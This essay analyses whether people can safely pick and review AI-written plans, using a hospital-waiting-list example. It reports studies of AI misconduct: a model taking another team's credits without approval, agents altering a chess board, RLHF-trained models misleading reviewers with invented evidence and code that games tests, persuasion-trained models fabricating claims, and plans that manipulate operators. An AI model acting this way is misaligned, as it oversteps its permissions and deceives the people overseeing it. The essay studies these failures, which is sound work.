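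Making the approved method impossible to complete had the largest effect, raising shortcuts from 4 in 210 runs (about 2%) to 37 in 210 (about 18%). Telling the models that success was critical made no difference. In one job, a model had to keep online services running on too small a budget. GLM-5.1 covered the gap by taking 500 credits from another team without the required approval, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the job unfinished.

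The researchers had designed the jobs so that, with the approved method blocked, the models could complete them only by taking a shortcut that broke a rule. The models usually behaved well and completed only about 12% of the jobs, but every successful run broke a rule. This is a small-scale example of the second premise. It also suggests an option for the ministry, which can accept a report that the target is out of reach, although an AI that searches only for successful plans would never produce such a report.

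*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes a similar pattern in chess, where AI agents playing Stockfish occasionally altered the board in their own favour, especially after being told that normal play could not win. Other tests use a model's refusal to shut down as a stand-in for seeking power.

These tasks are much easier than the ones Bensinger had in mind. Their designers already knew a solution and had chosen a shortcut to watch for, so the models didn't need to discover a new way of gaining power. The tasks were also short and took place in simulated systems where nothing irreversible could happen. A model that leaves another team's credits alone may behave differently in a year-long project with thousands of possible shortcuts, including some that no rule covers.

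Thorstad ran a quick test based on the computer scientist Stuart Russell's example of an AI that gives everyone tumours so it can test cancer cures faster. He told GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. GPT-4o listed sensible strategies, and it refused when he asked about the tumours. This is encouraging, but his question named the harm. A model might include the file-closing step without recognising any harm, because the step looks like routine administration.

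The written tests are also limited because nobody carries out the answers. Researchers can use them to estimate how many of the plans a model *writes* are harmful, but the second premise is about plans that would *work*. For hospital queues, researchers could narrow this gap by asking a model for 100 plans, having experienced managers mark the ones that would probably succeed, and counting the harmful plans among those. They couldn't do this for whole-brain emulation, because it has no experienced managers to ask.

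## Why choosing the best-looking plan can choose a bad one

Even if only a minority of working plans were harmful, officials would still have to avoid those plans. The argument's fourth premise is that people cannot reliably tell which plans are harmful. Part of the case for this premise is theoretical. A plan's true value is how good it would be if carried out, and its apparent value is how good it looks to the person choosing. Officials can choose only by apparent value, so as they compare more plans, the one they choose is more likely to look best partly because they overestimated it.

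### Siren worlds and marketing worlds

Stuart Armstrong's *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* (2014) describes an extreme version of the problem. Armstrong imagines a superintelligent AI that is secretly evil. Its makers have confined it so that it can only design future worlds and show them to people, along with the steps that would bring each one about. If people approve a world, it comes into existence exactly as designed. The AI can do harm only by choosing which worlds to show.

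People judge each world by what Armstrong calls inspection criteria, which include their values, how they follow up first impressions, the statistics they use to summarise what they see, and any clever checks they can think of. A whole future is far more complicated than these criteria, so the AI can satisfy all of them and still hide suffering where nobody will look. Armstrong calls the result a siren world. He thought he might fall for one that seemed wrong and frightening at first but appeared to teach him more about his own values the longer he studied it.

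Armstrong used the evil AI only to show that siren worlds are possible. If they are, a search through all possible worlds will eventually reach them, even if nobody designed them and the search has no goals. He conceded that they may be rare, because a siren world needs both the suffering and the machinery to hide it. Good worlds that look wonderful might be much more common.

Armstrong saw another danger in "marketing worlds", which are optimized only to impress the inspectors. They need not contain any hidden evil, but they outrank good worlds because everything in them is there to make a good impression. In the comments, he compared two superintelligences competing for a human observer's approval. One has a population of independently happy people, and the other has puppets it fully controls. The puppets will score higher on whatever scale the observer uses, because the happy people don't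 spend all their time showing that they are happy.

Suppose the ministry's officials judge plans by the projected average wait, a visit to a pilot hospital and letters from patients. A marketing plan would spend heavily on the pilot hospital and have every letter answered within a day. The officials could add an automatic filter and a written summary, but a search that ranks plans by how well they do on the whole procedure would then find one that passes the filter, reads well in summary and impresses the officials who visit the hospital.

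The ministry's plan generator ranks plans by average wait, so only the officials' choice of a favourite favours plans that impress them. This effect is much stronger if the search itself scores plans by the officials' approval.

### The best-looking of 100 plans

How much damage this pressure does depends on what kind of mistakes the officials make. Let *V* be a plan's true value, *X* the officials' error and *U* the apparent value:

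*U* = *V* + *X*

Suppose that *V* and *X* are independent, and that each follows a normal distribution (the familiar bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa's *When is Goodhart catastrophic* (2023) gives a formula for the true value to expect from a plan whose apparent value is *t*:

E[*V* | *U* = *t*] = *t* × Cov(*U*, *V*) / Var(*U*)

Here the covariance is 1 and the variance is 2, so officials should expect a plan's true value to be half its apparent value. On average, the best-looking of 100 plans has an apparent value of about 3.5 and a true value of about 1.8.

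The officials will be disappointed, but they have still chosen well. A plan picked at random would have an expected value of 0, and even officials who made no mistakes would get only about 2.5 from the best of 100. The chance that the best-looking plan is worse than average is 1 in 101. Poor judges do worse. If the officials' errors have a standard deviation of 3, the best-looking plan appears to be worth 7.9 but is really worth about 0.8.

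Decision analysts call this disappointment the optimizer's curse. Smith and Winkler showed in *The optimizer's curse* (2006) that it occurs even when each estimate is unbiased. In their simplest example, three options all have a true value of 0, and each estimate has a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the chosen option is worth 0.85 less than its estimate on average.

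The curse weakens when the options' true values differ. According to Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction, the expected disappointment falls to 0.54 when the true values are one unit apart, and the selector picks the best option 73% of the time. Their original paper had put that disappointment at 0.22. When the values are three units apart, the expected disappointment is 0.07 and the selector picks the best option 98% of the time.

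Smith and Winkler propose using Bayesian statistics to lower each estimate according to how unreliable it is. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, describes a paper with much the same idea that appeared a year after theirs and received three citations in 20 years.

If all 100 plans are equally hard to judge, marking them down halves every score, so the officials choose the same plan but expect less from it. Marking plans down changes their choice only when some plans are harder to judge than others. Suppose a familiar plan scores 3, and the officials' error for such plans has a standard deviation of 1. A strange plan scores 4, but the standard deviation of their error is 2. The plans' expected true values are 3/2 = 1.5 and 4/5 = 0.8, so the officials should prefer the familiar plan even though the strange one scored higher.

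### When a few errors are enormous

Normally distributed errors are almost never huge. In a heavy-tailed distribution, extreme values are much more common, because the chance of exceeding a given size falls more slowly than any exponential curve as that size increases. Thomas and Kwa asked how this affects Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

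Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a result for officials who accept only plans with an apparent value of at least *t*. If the errors are independent of true value and have sufficiently heavier tails, then as *t* grows:

E[*V* | *U* ≥ *t*] → E[*V*]

Officials who are extremely selective end up with plans that are no better on average than plans picked at random. A plan can look extraordinary because it is extraordinary or because the officials have greatly overrated it. If errors that large are far more common than extraordinary plans, nearly all the top-ranked plans are ordinary ones that the officials have overrated.

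The table below shows how this happens. True values are normally distributed, as before. In the last column, the errors follow Student's *t* distribution with three degrees of freedom, a bell-shaped curve with heavy tails.

| Lowest apparent value that officials accept | Average true value with normal errors | Average true value with heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
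| 5 | 2.7 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 5.1 | 0.3 |
| 30 | 15.0 | 0.1 |

A moderate standard helps whether errors are normal or heavy-tailed, but with heavy-tailed errors a very high standard loses most of the benefit. About 1 plan in 900 has an apparent value of 10 or more when errors are heavy-tailed, compared with fewer than one in a trillion when they are normal. A ministry that keeps receiving plans that seem astonishingly good should therefore suspect its own judgement.

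It's unclear which column describes real officials. An official who misjudges the cost of radiographers may be off by 20% but is unlikely to be off by a factor of 100. But an official who misses the file-closing step may rate a disastrous plan as the best on the list. Thomas and Kwa, whose own example is people rating AI-written proposals for aligning AI, don't know how the true quality of such proposals varies, so they recommend evaluation methods whose errors have light tails.

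Kwa and colleagues tested two automatic judges, called reward models, which are trained to score text roughly as people would. They had the models score tens of thousands of random and AI-written strings. Most of the score distributions looked light-tailed, though one was ambiguous. This is mildly reassuring about those two models, but people reading a long plan may make very different mistakes. Kwa and colleagues also warn that future reward models could have heavy-tailed errors, because heavy tails are common in the real world.

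Critics mostly objected to the assumption that errors are independent of true value. One reviewer of Thomas and Kwa's work argued that an expert's opinion of an alignment proposal is normally some evidence of its value, but is no evidence if the proposal contains superhumanly clever manipulation. Errors caused by such manipulation would not behave like random noise. Thomas and Kwa agree that independence is a strong assumption, and without it, light tails do not guarantee success.

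In a counterexample from the same discussion, officials make normally distributed errors about ordinary plans, those with true values between −1 and 1, and no errors about any others. They are better judges than officials who make such errors about every plan. But if they set a very high standard, almost every plan that meets it is an ordinary one they have overrated, because errors no longer raise the ratings of some exceptional plans.

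Another reader thought "catastrophic" was the wrong word for a result that is no worse than choosing at random. Thomas and Kwa replied that they had borrowed the word from machine learning, and that selection can't do worse than chance if errors are independent. It can do worse only if looking good comes at the expense of being good. They considered that danger more important overall, though they had not set out to model it.

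Armstrong's readers had already argued about whether looking good comes at the expense of being good. One pointed out that the best-looking world need not be especially bad just because it isn't the best one. If apparent value is people's best estimate of true value, the best-looking world is still their best choice. Armstrong answered that impressing people uses effort that could have gone elsewhere, so a world with as many bananas as possible probably has no apples. Similarly, every pound the ministry spends on making the pilot hospital impressive is a pound less for the hospitals that nobody visits.

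Another commenter replied that good things tend to occur together. Engineers who optimize a car for speed and efficiency will get an aerodynamic car even if they don't aim for one, and a society with few abortions would probably also have less poverty and fewer unwanted pregnancies. Armstrong responded that an AI told to minimize abortions would produce a world with no conceptions, or no people.

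They were talking about different parts of the range of plans. Among the plans that health officials usually see, shorter waits probably go with more staff and better care. That pattern is weak evidence about the plan with the shortest average wait, because lowering the average by closing files costs much less than lowering it by hiring radiographers.

### Stopping at an acceptable plan

Armstrong's remedies all involve selecting less strongly. For example, people could decide what counts as an acceptable world and then pick one of those at random, which is a form of satisficing (settling for good enough). This would probably avoid siren and marketing worlds, which get the highest scores but are greatly outnumbered by worlds that are merely acceptable.

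People could also rank a limited number of random worlds. A thousand worlds would be very unlikely to include a siren world, but also unlikely to include a good one. Armstrong guessed that finding good ones would take at least a trillion. He preferred a commenter's suggestion that people go through the worlds one at a time and take the first acceptable one.

In an example from the comments, 1 world in 10¹⁰⁰ is acceptable, 1 in 10¹²⁰ is a siren world, and people always choose the highest-ranked world in their sample. If they look at 10¹⁰² worlds, they can expect about 100 acceptable ones, and the chance of a siren is 1 in 10¹⁸. If they look at 10¹²², they can expect about 100 sirens and will choose one of them. Sample sizes from about 10¹⁰¹ to 10¹¹⁸ are reasonably safe, but to pick one in that range, people would have to know roughly how common both kinds of world are. They don't need to know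 this if they take the first world that passes inspection, because the chance that it is a siren is about 1 in 10²⁰ however long the search lasts.

Armstrong's other suggestion was to consider only the results of real decisions. Twenty-five yes-or-no choices, such as which of 25 AIs to switch on or which shares to buy, give about 33 million (2²⁵) possible futures. A set this small is unlikely to include a marketing world, provided that none of the AIs is trying to satisfy the inspectors. Because the decisions matter, the set is also much more likely to include an acceptable future than a random sample of the same size is.

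This idea suits the ministry well. Officials could list 25 measures they understand, such as evening scans or extra radiographers, and have the AI look for the best combination. A step that closes patients' files could appear in the plan only if an official had listed it. The measures might still interact badly, but officials would have far less to check than in a long plan that could contain anything.

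All these remedies assume that bad worlds which look good are rare, and that assumption is their weak point. One commenter observed that a world run by an "almost-friendly" AI, one whose values are slightly wrong, could look like a siren world. Such worlds might be common, since it is easier to get an AI's values nearly right than exactly right. Armstrong found this interesting and did not rebut it. If there were 99 nearly right designs for every right one, and inspectors could not tell them apart, the first world they accepted would be bad 99% of the time. Searching less would not help, because most of the worlds that looked acceptable would still be bad.

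Another objection is that one of the 25 decisions might be whether to buy shares in a small AI company that later builds a paperclip maximiser. That machine would have a reason to make any world containing it look attractive. If inspectors viewed a predicted image of a random spot on Earth, they might see a billboard that persuaded them to build the machine and gave instructions for doing so. This could happen only with an extremely detailed prediction of a world containing such an AI, so a list of hospital measures carries no comparable risk.

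Satisficing can also fail if people set the standard too high. Kwa and colleagues note that their model, which accepts everything above a threshold, could describe a satisficer who picks at random from the acceptable options. The table therefore applies to satisficing too. When errors are heavy-tailed, a satisficer who requires an apparent value of 10 does worse than one who requires 3. Taking the first acceptable plan also doesn't protect the ministry from a planner with its own goals, because the planner decides which plan comes first.

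Armstrong later softened his view. When a reader asked whether people should model their uncertainty and preferences carefully instead of avoiding optimization, he largely agreed, but thought that "some anti-optimising pressure might still be useful". Another way to apply such pressure is to keep the AI's proposals close to those people would make.

### Training on what reviewers approve

Human selection can happen long before the officials see a plan. Many developers train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, a reward model learns to imitate the ratings, and training adjusts the language model until its answers score well. Like Ofria's test for fast-copying organisms, this process can favour flaws the raters miss.

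Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small language models on two tasks. One was to read a long passage, choose between two answers to a question and argue for the choice. The other was to write programs. They recruited 35 experienced readers to judge the answers and 10 computing or electronics students to judge the programs, and paid both groups more for being right. The readers had three minutes for each question, and the students had 10 minutes for each program and could run it.

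In each of three cases, training raised approval of the answers but barely changed their correctness. On the reading task, approval rose by 9.4 percentage points when the reward model came from ordinary users' votes on chatbot answers, and by 6.0 points when the reward model was made for the task. In programming, approval rose by 14.3 points.

People also became worse at spotting mistakes. The share of wrong answers that readers accepted as correct rose from 46.7% to 70.2% with the reward model based on users' votes, and from 41.0% to 65.1% with the one made for the task. For programs, the share rose by 18.3 points.

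The models learned to defend wrong answers with cherry-picked or invented evidence and consistent but untrue arguments. Some of their programs were partly wrong but passed every test the students wrote. The researchers had rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available, because students in a pilot study wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program. The trained model's programs were also harder to read and contained fewer of the common errors people usually check for.

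Nobody had told the models to mislead anyone. Wen and colleagues tried a detection method based on a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did no better than chance on these models.

In the earlier calculation, the ministry's officials approved one in five harmful plans, and 64% of the plans they approved were harmful. If training on approval caused a similar change, raising the share of harmful plans they approved by 24 points to 44%, about 80% of approved plans would be harmful.

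The experiment used models with about 7 billion parameters, which were small even in 2024, and its reviewers had little time. Officials who had a week and could make phone calls would probably do better. But the comparison between trained and untrained models was fair, because the reviewers had the same amount of time for each and did not know which model had written what.

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) studied a more direct kind of pressure, using records of criminal trials at London's Old Bailey from 1674 to 1913. One AI played the prosecutor and received a fixed list of evidence. Another played a juror and reported how strongly it believed the defendant was guilty after each of three exchanges. The researchers trained the prosecutor almost entirely on how far it moved the juror's belief.

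Before training, the smaller of the two main prosecutor models raised a stubborn juror's belief in guilt from 10% to about 59% on average. After training, it raised that belief to about 96%. But the number of invented claims also rose, from about one per trial to more than six. The average number of different improper methods, such as misrepresenting evidence or pressuring the juror to change its mind, rose by more than 25%. The models also invented more claims when selling houses or giving nutrition advice, which they had not been trained to do.

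The prosecutors had honest alternatives. Logical argument also tended to move the juror, but the score did not distinguish it from fabrication. The smaller model used false information in 73% of trials after training against a neutral juror, and in nearly all trials after training against a stubborn one. If developers train a planner on officials' verdicts, stricter officials may therefore teach it to fabricate more, unless they also catch and penalise the fabrications.

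Some of the false claims were apparently not deliberate. When Wei and colleagues asked the models whether invented claims were true, later versions were more likely than earlier ones to say yes. So asking a planner whether its plan is accurate may become less useful as training continues. Training the models to detect fabrications did not reliably make them more honest. Combining guidance on acceptable methods, penalties for improper ones, and a few clean examples worked best.

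The juror in these trials was an AI, so the figures do not show how easily people would fall for the same methods. They are more relevant to a ministry that asks an AI to read the plans first. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) tested how language models respond when a user disputes their answers. Rebuttals with more reasoning persuaded the models more often, whether or not the reasoning was correct. One confidently worded type persuaded them 84.5% of the time and was among the worst at correcting their mistakes. But in every setting the models were less likely to abandon a right answer than a wrong one, so their judgement was still of some use.

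### Turner's objection to searching against a grader

Alexander Turner, whose theorems about random goals appeared earlier, objected in 2022 to designs in which an actor proposes plans and a grader rates them. Suppose developers want an AI to make diamonds. They train a grader to predict how many diamonds a plan will produce, and motivate the actor to get the highest possible grade. Turner argues that this actor would pursue high grades rather than diamonds, so it would look for any plan that fools the grader into giving a high grade, even if the developers improved the grader.

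Turner compared two imaginary children whose mother wants them to work hard at school. One cares only about what his mother would judge to be hard work, so he has a reason to learn what she fails to notice. The other cares about working hard, and although he may misjudge how to do it, he gains nothing by deceiving his mother or himself. Turner thought it foolish to build a system in which one part tries to trick another. He was about 95% confident that nobody would train a grader able to withstand an actor of equal intelligence.

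Readers pointed out that the well-meaning child could also make terrible mistakes, such as reading some popular neuroscience and asking a friend to operate on his brain to make him more hardworking. Turner accepted this, but said the child would not be searching for such errors on purpose. His follow-up, *Alignment allows “nonrobust” decision-influences and doesn’t require robust grading*, argues that an agent's values do not have to withstand a determined search for their flaws, because the agent uses them to steer its thinking and is not trying to get a high score from them.

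Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, agreed the danger was real but asked what the alternative was. Developers have to give the second child his values somehow, and they could get those slightly wrong too. They might produce a child who values difficult work, enrols in harder and harder courses and gets worse and worse grades. An AI rewarded by mistake for pictures of diamonds might learn to want the pictures. Strong optimization towards the wrong values would then be just as dangerous as strong optimization towards a high grade. Shah also thought a flawed grader could be good enough, as long as the actor could not exploit its flaws.

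Turner suggested that a sensible agent would think of a few plans and choose among them, instead of searching every possible plan for the one with the highest grade. Shah replied that this is not safe in itself, because its safety depends on where the few plans come from.

Shah seems right that building an AI with good values is at least as hard as building a good grader. Turner's objection still helps the ministry distinguish two designs that look alike to the officials. In one, the AI ranks plans by waiting times and officials pick the best-looking of 100, which applies less than 7 bits of selection towards whatever impresses them. In the other, the AI compares a billion drafts using a model of the officials' tastes and sends them the highest-scoring one, which applies about 30 bits of selection towards approval before they open the document.

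## What people catch when they review and carry out plans

No matter how strongly a search favours plans that look good, officials still read the plan it returns, and their staff still have to carry it out. Commenting on the debate between Ngo and Yudkowsky in November 2021, Rohin Shah argued that this makes it harder for an AI to cause a catastrophe than if it acted for itself. If an AI only states its plans, he argued, a plan can cause human extinction only if it is too complicated for the people carrying it out to see that it leads to an outcome they don't want.

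Shah thought this would raise the level of intelligence at which an AI becomes deadly, but would not solve the problem. He saw a real chance that this would be enough until people could use AI for a "pivotal act", something drastic enough to stop a careless developer from destroying the world.

Yudkowsky saw no significant improvement in safety from having people review and carry out an AI's plans. If people are going to save the world with those plans, the plans have to be powerful enough to work when people carry them out. An AI could produce plans too weak to have huge consequences, but then it would make almost no difference. He suspected that people who expect plans to be both powerful and safe imagine the AI supplying instructions for microscopic machines when they're asked how powerful it is, but giving a mathematician a hint when they're asked how safe it is. Nobody could check the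 plans for the machines, which would be megabytes of instructions for putting trillions of atoms in place.

Shah suggested some examples in between, where an AI could label the parts of another AI's neural network in words people understand, rewrite the network as readable code, or look for inputs that make it misbehave. Yudkowsky considered these more of the clever tricks researchers already planned to try, and he did not expect them to be enough. Shah thought the underlying disagreement was about how hard alignment is. If it is fairly easy, modest help that people can check may be enough.

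### Plans that people cannot check

Yudkowsky stated his view more generally in 2022, in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a long list of his reasons for pessimism. He wrote that there is "no pivotal output of an AGI that is humanly checkable" and safe to use once checked. (An AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly an AI that can do most of what people can.) He gave three reasons. A powerful AI considers options that people would never think of, and its outputs affect a world nobody fully understands. Also, if people can't already carry out a pivotal act, a plan for one must rely on something they don't know, so they would have trouble predicting its results.

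He compares this to showing the design of an air conditioner to people in the thirteenth century. They could study every part without seeing why the air comes out cold, because the machine relies on physical laws they don't know.

People who could not have found a plan may still be able to test it, or learn the missing fact from the plan and check that. For example, people who couldn't predict what an air conditioner does could build one and feel the air. Yudkowsky also wants people to understand all of a plan's effects before anybody carries it out, a standard that no hospital plan written by civil servants meets. Officials usually try to rule out particular kinds of harm, which is easier.

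His claim is more convincing when people can't try the plan on a small scale first, or when its author wants to fool them. He points out that nobody can be sure of seeing through an equally clever human who is trying to fool them. Neither condition has to be true of a plan to shorten hospital queues, and the ministry does not need a pivotal act.

Shah and Yudkowsky were arguing about plans too complicated to understand. But a reviewer can also understand every step and never ask the question that would reveal the harm, or be able to spot a fault but approve the plan anyway out of habit or haste. The ministry's list-cleaning plan could get through either way, since any official can understand its nineteenth step.

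### A fusion generator in the garage

The fusion design that Wentworth worried about comes from *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario*. Its narrator uses a future language model to design a generator simple enough to build in a garage, then shares the design online. The world gets cheap, clean power, but before long anyone can also build a thermonuclear warhead at home. The model would have produced a warning if anyone had asked about this risk, but nobody did, and nothing else prompted one.

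Wentworth concludes that restricting an AI to actions people can undo would not be enough, because nobody can take back information once it has spread. He also compares a tool AI to a table saw, which is safe only if its user is careful. Relying on the user's care usually works for saws, because everyone can see how a saw might hurt them. But the main reason to want a powerful AI is to solve problems too complicated for people, and people are least likely to know the dangers of those problems.

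He would rather build the protection into the tool, as with saws that stop when the blade touches skin. That way a designer has to think of the danger once, instead of users having to think of it every time. If users forget the crucial question in 1% of projects, the chance that at least one of 100 projects goes wrong is 63%.

One commenter objected that nothing is perfectly safe, and that accident rates have probably been falling for centuries as people learned from their mistakes. How much this helps depends on how fast people learn. Suppose the chance of a disaster is 10% in the first year. If it stays at 10%, the chance of avoiding one for 50 years is about 0.5%. If it halves every year, the chance of never having one is about 81%. But people can learn from an accident only if they survive it and notice what caused it, and garage warheads would make that difficult.

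Another reader reasonably thought the scenario was about misuse, since the AI did what its user wanted and the danger came from giving everyone the technology. A third suggested that an AI should help only once it believes the user understands the consequences.

The ministry can apply Wentworth's advice about designers without changing the AI. It could require every plan to state what happens to each group of patients who leave a waiting list without treatment. Officials would then have to think of that question only once, instead of remembering it when they are busy. But a standard list of questions covers only the harms that somebody has already thought of. Officials could also ask the AI which questions to ask, but this would help little if they couldn't judge the answers.

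### Participants who trusted faulty plans

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested how well people judge an AI's plans for everyday tasks. The 248 participants worked through six simulated tasks, including changing currency, paying a credit card bill and arranging a trip to Japan. An agent built on the language model GPT-3.5 wrote a plan for each task and then carried it out. Three of the plans were correct and three had faults. About half of the participants could edit the plans. Separately, about half could approve or correct each action as the agent worked. All participants said whether they trusted each plan to produce the right result.

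Among participants who could not edit the plans, an average of about 13% distrusted the faulty plans, and about 13% distrusted the correct ones. If trusting a plan counts as approving it, these participants approved good and bad plans about equally often, so their approval added no safety.

Not all of this trust was misplaced, because some faults did not matter much. The faulty plan for the credit card bill, for example, still led to the right result more than 70% of the time when nobody edited it. The currency plan is a better test because it failed every time it was left unedited. It put two transactions into one step, so the agent carried out only one of them. About 84% of the participants who could not edit this plan trusted it.

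Overall, participants' edits slightly lowered the quality of the plans. Editing raised the success rate for the currency task from zero to between 10% and 13%, but participants also spoiled plans that had been correct. When the agent worked without supervision, its success rate at setting an alarm was 95% with the original plan and 75% after participants had a chance to edit it.

The participants were online workers who earned about £8 an hour, plus a bonus of five pence for each good plan or correct result, and nobody's money was at risk. One participant admitted leaving most of the plans alone because "they looked fine". Officials with a week to read a plan would probably do better. But these plans were short and on familiar subjects, and nobody had designed them to deceive.

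### Approving an agent's commands

Programmers who use coding agents regularly make similar decisions. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission to take an action, such as running a command, but reject 39% of the plans it presents.

The gap between approval rates for plans and permission requests suggests that people question plans but approve permission requests just to move on. However, a 97% approval rate for requests does not prove that people are careless, because a careful reviewer would approve the same share if only the other 3% were bad. Users who reject a plan also may not have spotted any harm in it, since they may simply prefer a different design.

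Anthropic also reports a more direct test of carelessness. A research company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more other requests.

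The commands were clearly dangerous, so habit and haste are better explanations than a lack of understanding. If the ministry's officials caught only 13.6% of harmful plans instead of 80%, the share of approved plans that are harmful would rise from 64% to 89%.

Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing most permission requests with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands, so it had an interest in the result. The testers were also not protecting their own work, and people may be more careful with files they care about. But that can't easily explain why testers did worse later in a session, since the work wasn't theirs at the start either. A ministry that asks an official to approve 200 small steps one at a time may therefore get less scrutiny than one that asks the official to judge a five-page plan.

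### Reviewing twice as much code

Habit can affect a whole organisation when AI produces work faster than people can read it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to complete twice as many pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which another developer normally reviews before it goes in.

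The company reached its target after ten months. By then AI was writing about 90% of the pull requests, and there were 3.1 times as many as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them. The review process changed a great deal:

| Share of pull requests | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
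| Reviewed by an automated tool | 19% | 84% |

People approved about half of all pull requests without writing anything, and this share hardly changed.

Reviewers do not seem to have trusted AI's work more than their colleagues'. Hao He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same developer in the same month, adjusting for size. Those labelled as AI-written were about as likely as the others to get a human review, and they received about 9% more comments. Reviewers had too much to read. The company was unusually keen on AI and did not limit spending on AI tools, so other companies may have seen smaller changes.

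Research on public code suggests the same. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers open-source projects from 224 organisations that work on AI. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no sign of AI use. The rate for pull requests with signs of AI use was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but this gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor. For developers who run fleets of AI agents, the rate was below 30%, but it was already only about 50% in early 2024, before such agents were in use.

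*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that most AI-generated pull requests in a sample from the code-hosting site GitHub got no review, and that AI agents did much of the reviewing that took place. When people took part, they were often giving the agent instructions rather than judging its work independently. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that projects scrutinized work done with AI less, and accepted it faster, when it came from developers with little ownership of the code than when it came from core members.

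However, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. So people who do review AI's work may be quite thorough, but this doesn't help with work that nobody reviews.

### What reverted code can reveal

If less review had let in many more faults, the software company's developers might have had to undo more changes, so Hao He and colleagues counted reverts (pull requests that undo earlier ones). Reverts fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The researchers take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. That seems fair, because if AI had been regularly breaking the company's product, somebody would have noticed and undone the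 changes.

A revert happens only after somebody notices a fault, traces it to a particular change and decides to undo that change instead of patching it. Suppose 10 of every 100 changes are faulty, and developers find and revert four of them. If the number of faulty changes doubles to 20 but developers find and revert only one in five, the revert rate stays at 4% while the number of faults left in the code rises from 6 to 16. Less review could cause both the increase in faults and the drop in detection, because people who read less code let in more faults and may also recognise fewer of them later.

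The researchers point out that reverts and follow-up fixes miss many defects, incidents and maintainability problems. The company's output was also highest in the last months of the study, so a lot of the AI-written code had little time to cause trouble.

The ministry's equivalent of a revert is reopening a patient's file. If few patients ask for this, the hospitals may have closed the right files, or patients may not know they have lost their places. Officials could find out which by phoning a random sample of people whose files the hospitals closed, including those who never complained.

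### When people carry out the plan

The argument's fifth premise is that nothing that happens while people carry out a plan removes the harm in time. A coding agent can finish a task minutes after a user approves it, but a hospital plan takes months and involves a lot of people. Clerks send the text messages, technicians change the list software, and doctors see the patients. They can watch what each step does, refuse to take part, and tell the ministry to stop.

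Suppose 20 clerks each have a 5% chance of realising that the file-closing step is harmful and refusing to carry it out. If their chances are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one refuses. In practice they would not be independent, because the clerks all receive the same ordinary-looking instruction. If it looks harmless to one, it will probably look harmless to most. Each clerk also sees only part of the plan, like the person in Yudkowsky's example who retypes a DNA sequence without knowing what it will make. And people refuse steps for reasons other than harm, so the ministry might lose its evening scans because nobody wants to work then.

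The *Plan-Then-Execute* experiment gives some support for having people watch each step. The plan for the trip to Japan was correct, but the agent often chose an itinerary that did not match the request. When participants could approve or correct each action, the success rate for the original plan rose from 6% to 23%. Their involvement during execution clearly helped only on this task, and most of them still failed to correct the mistake. Gaole He and colleagues nevertheless concluded that involving people in execution brought more consistent benefits than involving them in planning.

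The experiment also did not let participants change a plan once the agent had started on it, so anyone who noticed the missing currency transaction at that point could not add it. A ministry should avoid this restriction. One participant suggested going back and forth between planning and testing.

People may also get better at deciding when to step in. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes a study of millions of interactions with Anthropic's models. Experienced users approved fewer steps and let the agent run longer, but interrupted it more often when something seemed unusual. This may be a better use of limited attention than approving every step, though this pattern doesn't show whether they interrupted at the right moments.

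Some critics think that separating planning from execution achieves very little. In one forum discussion, a participant argued that the people who receive a plan are just the first part of the machinery that carries it out, much like robots or factories. Another replied with an example in which an operator asks an AI for a plan to make as many paperclips as possible, and the plan's first step is to persuade the operator that paperclips are the best thing in the world. The operator reads this step and never carries out the plan.

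The critic thought this could not happen with a competent AI. The operator would stop only if the persuasion failed, and the AI would foresee that failure and write a different plan. The defender answered that this is true only of a search that scores plans by what happens when people read them, not one that scores them as if somebody had already agreed to carry them out.

The critic accepted the distinction but didn't expect it to last, because people who see manipulative plans will correct the AI, and those corrections will train it to write plans that readers don't object to. The defender doubted that this had to happen. For the ministry, it depends on what officials do with a plan they reject. Throwing the plan away doesn't change the plan generator, but training the generator on rejections may make it better at avoiding objections, as in the experiments on training with human approval.

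### Harms that people can and can't undo

Even an official who is ready to stop the plan needs to see the harm early enough for stopping to help. Some harms from the hospital plans are easy to notice in time. If evening scans exhaust the radiographers, they will complain within weeks, and the hospital can go back to its old rota, so the ministry does not need to predict this kind of harm when it reads the plan.

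The closed files are harder to catch because the average wait falls before the patients find out. Suppose patients take six months on average to find out, with the same chance on any given day. Of 20 patients in one hospital, about three will find out in the first month, and there is a 96% chance that at least one will. So a short trial could reveal the problem if somebody reads the complaints and connects them to the plan.

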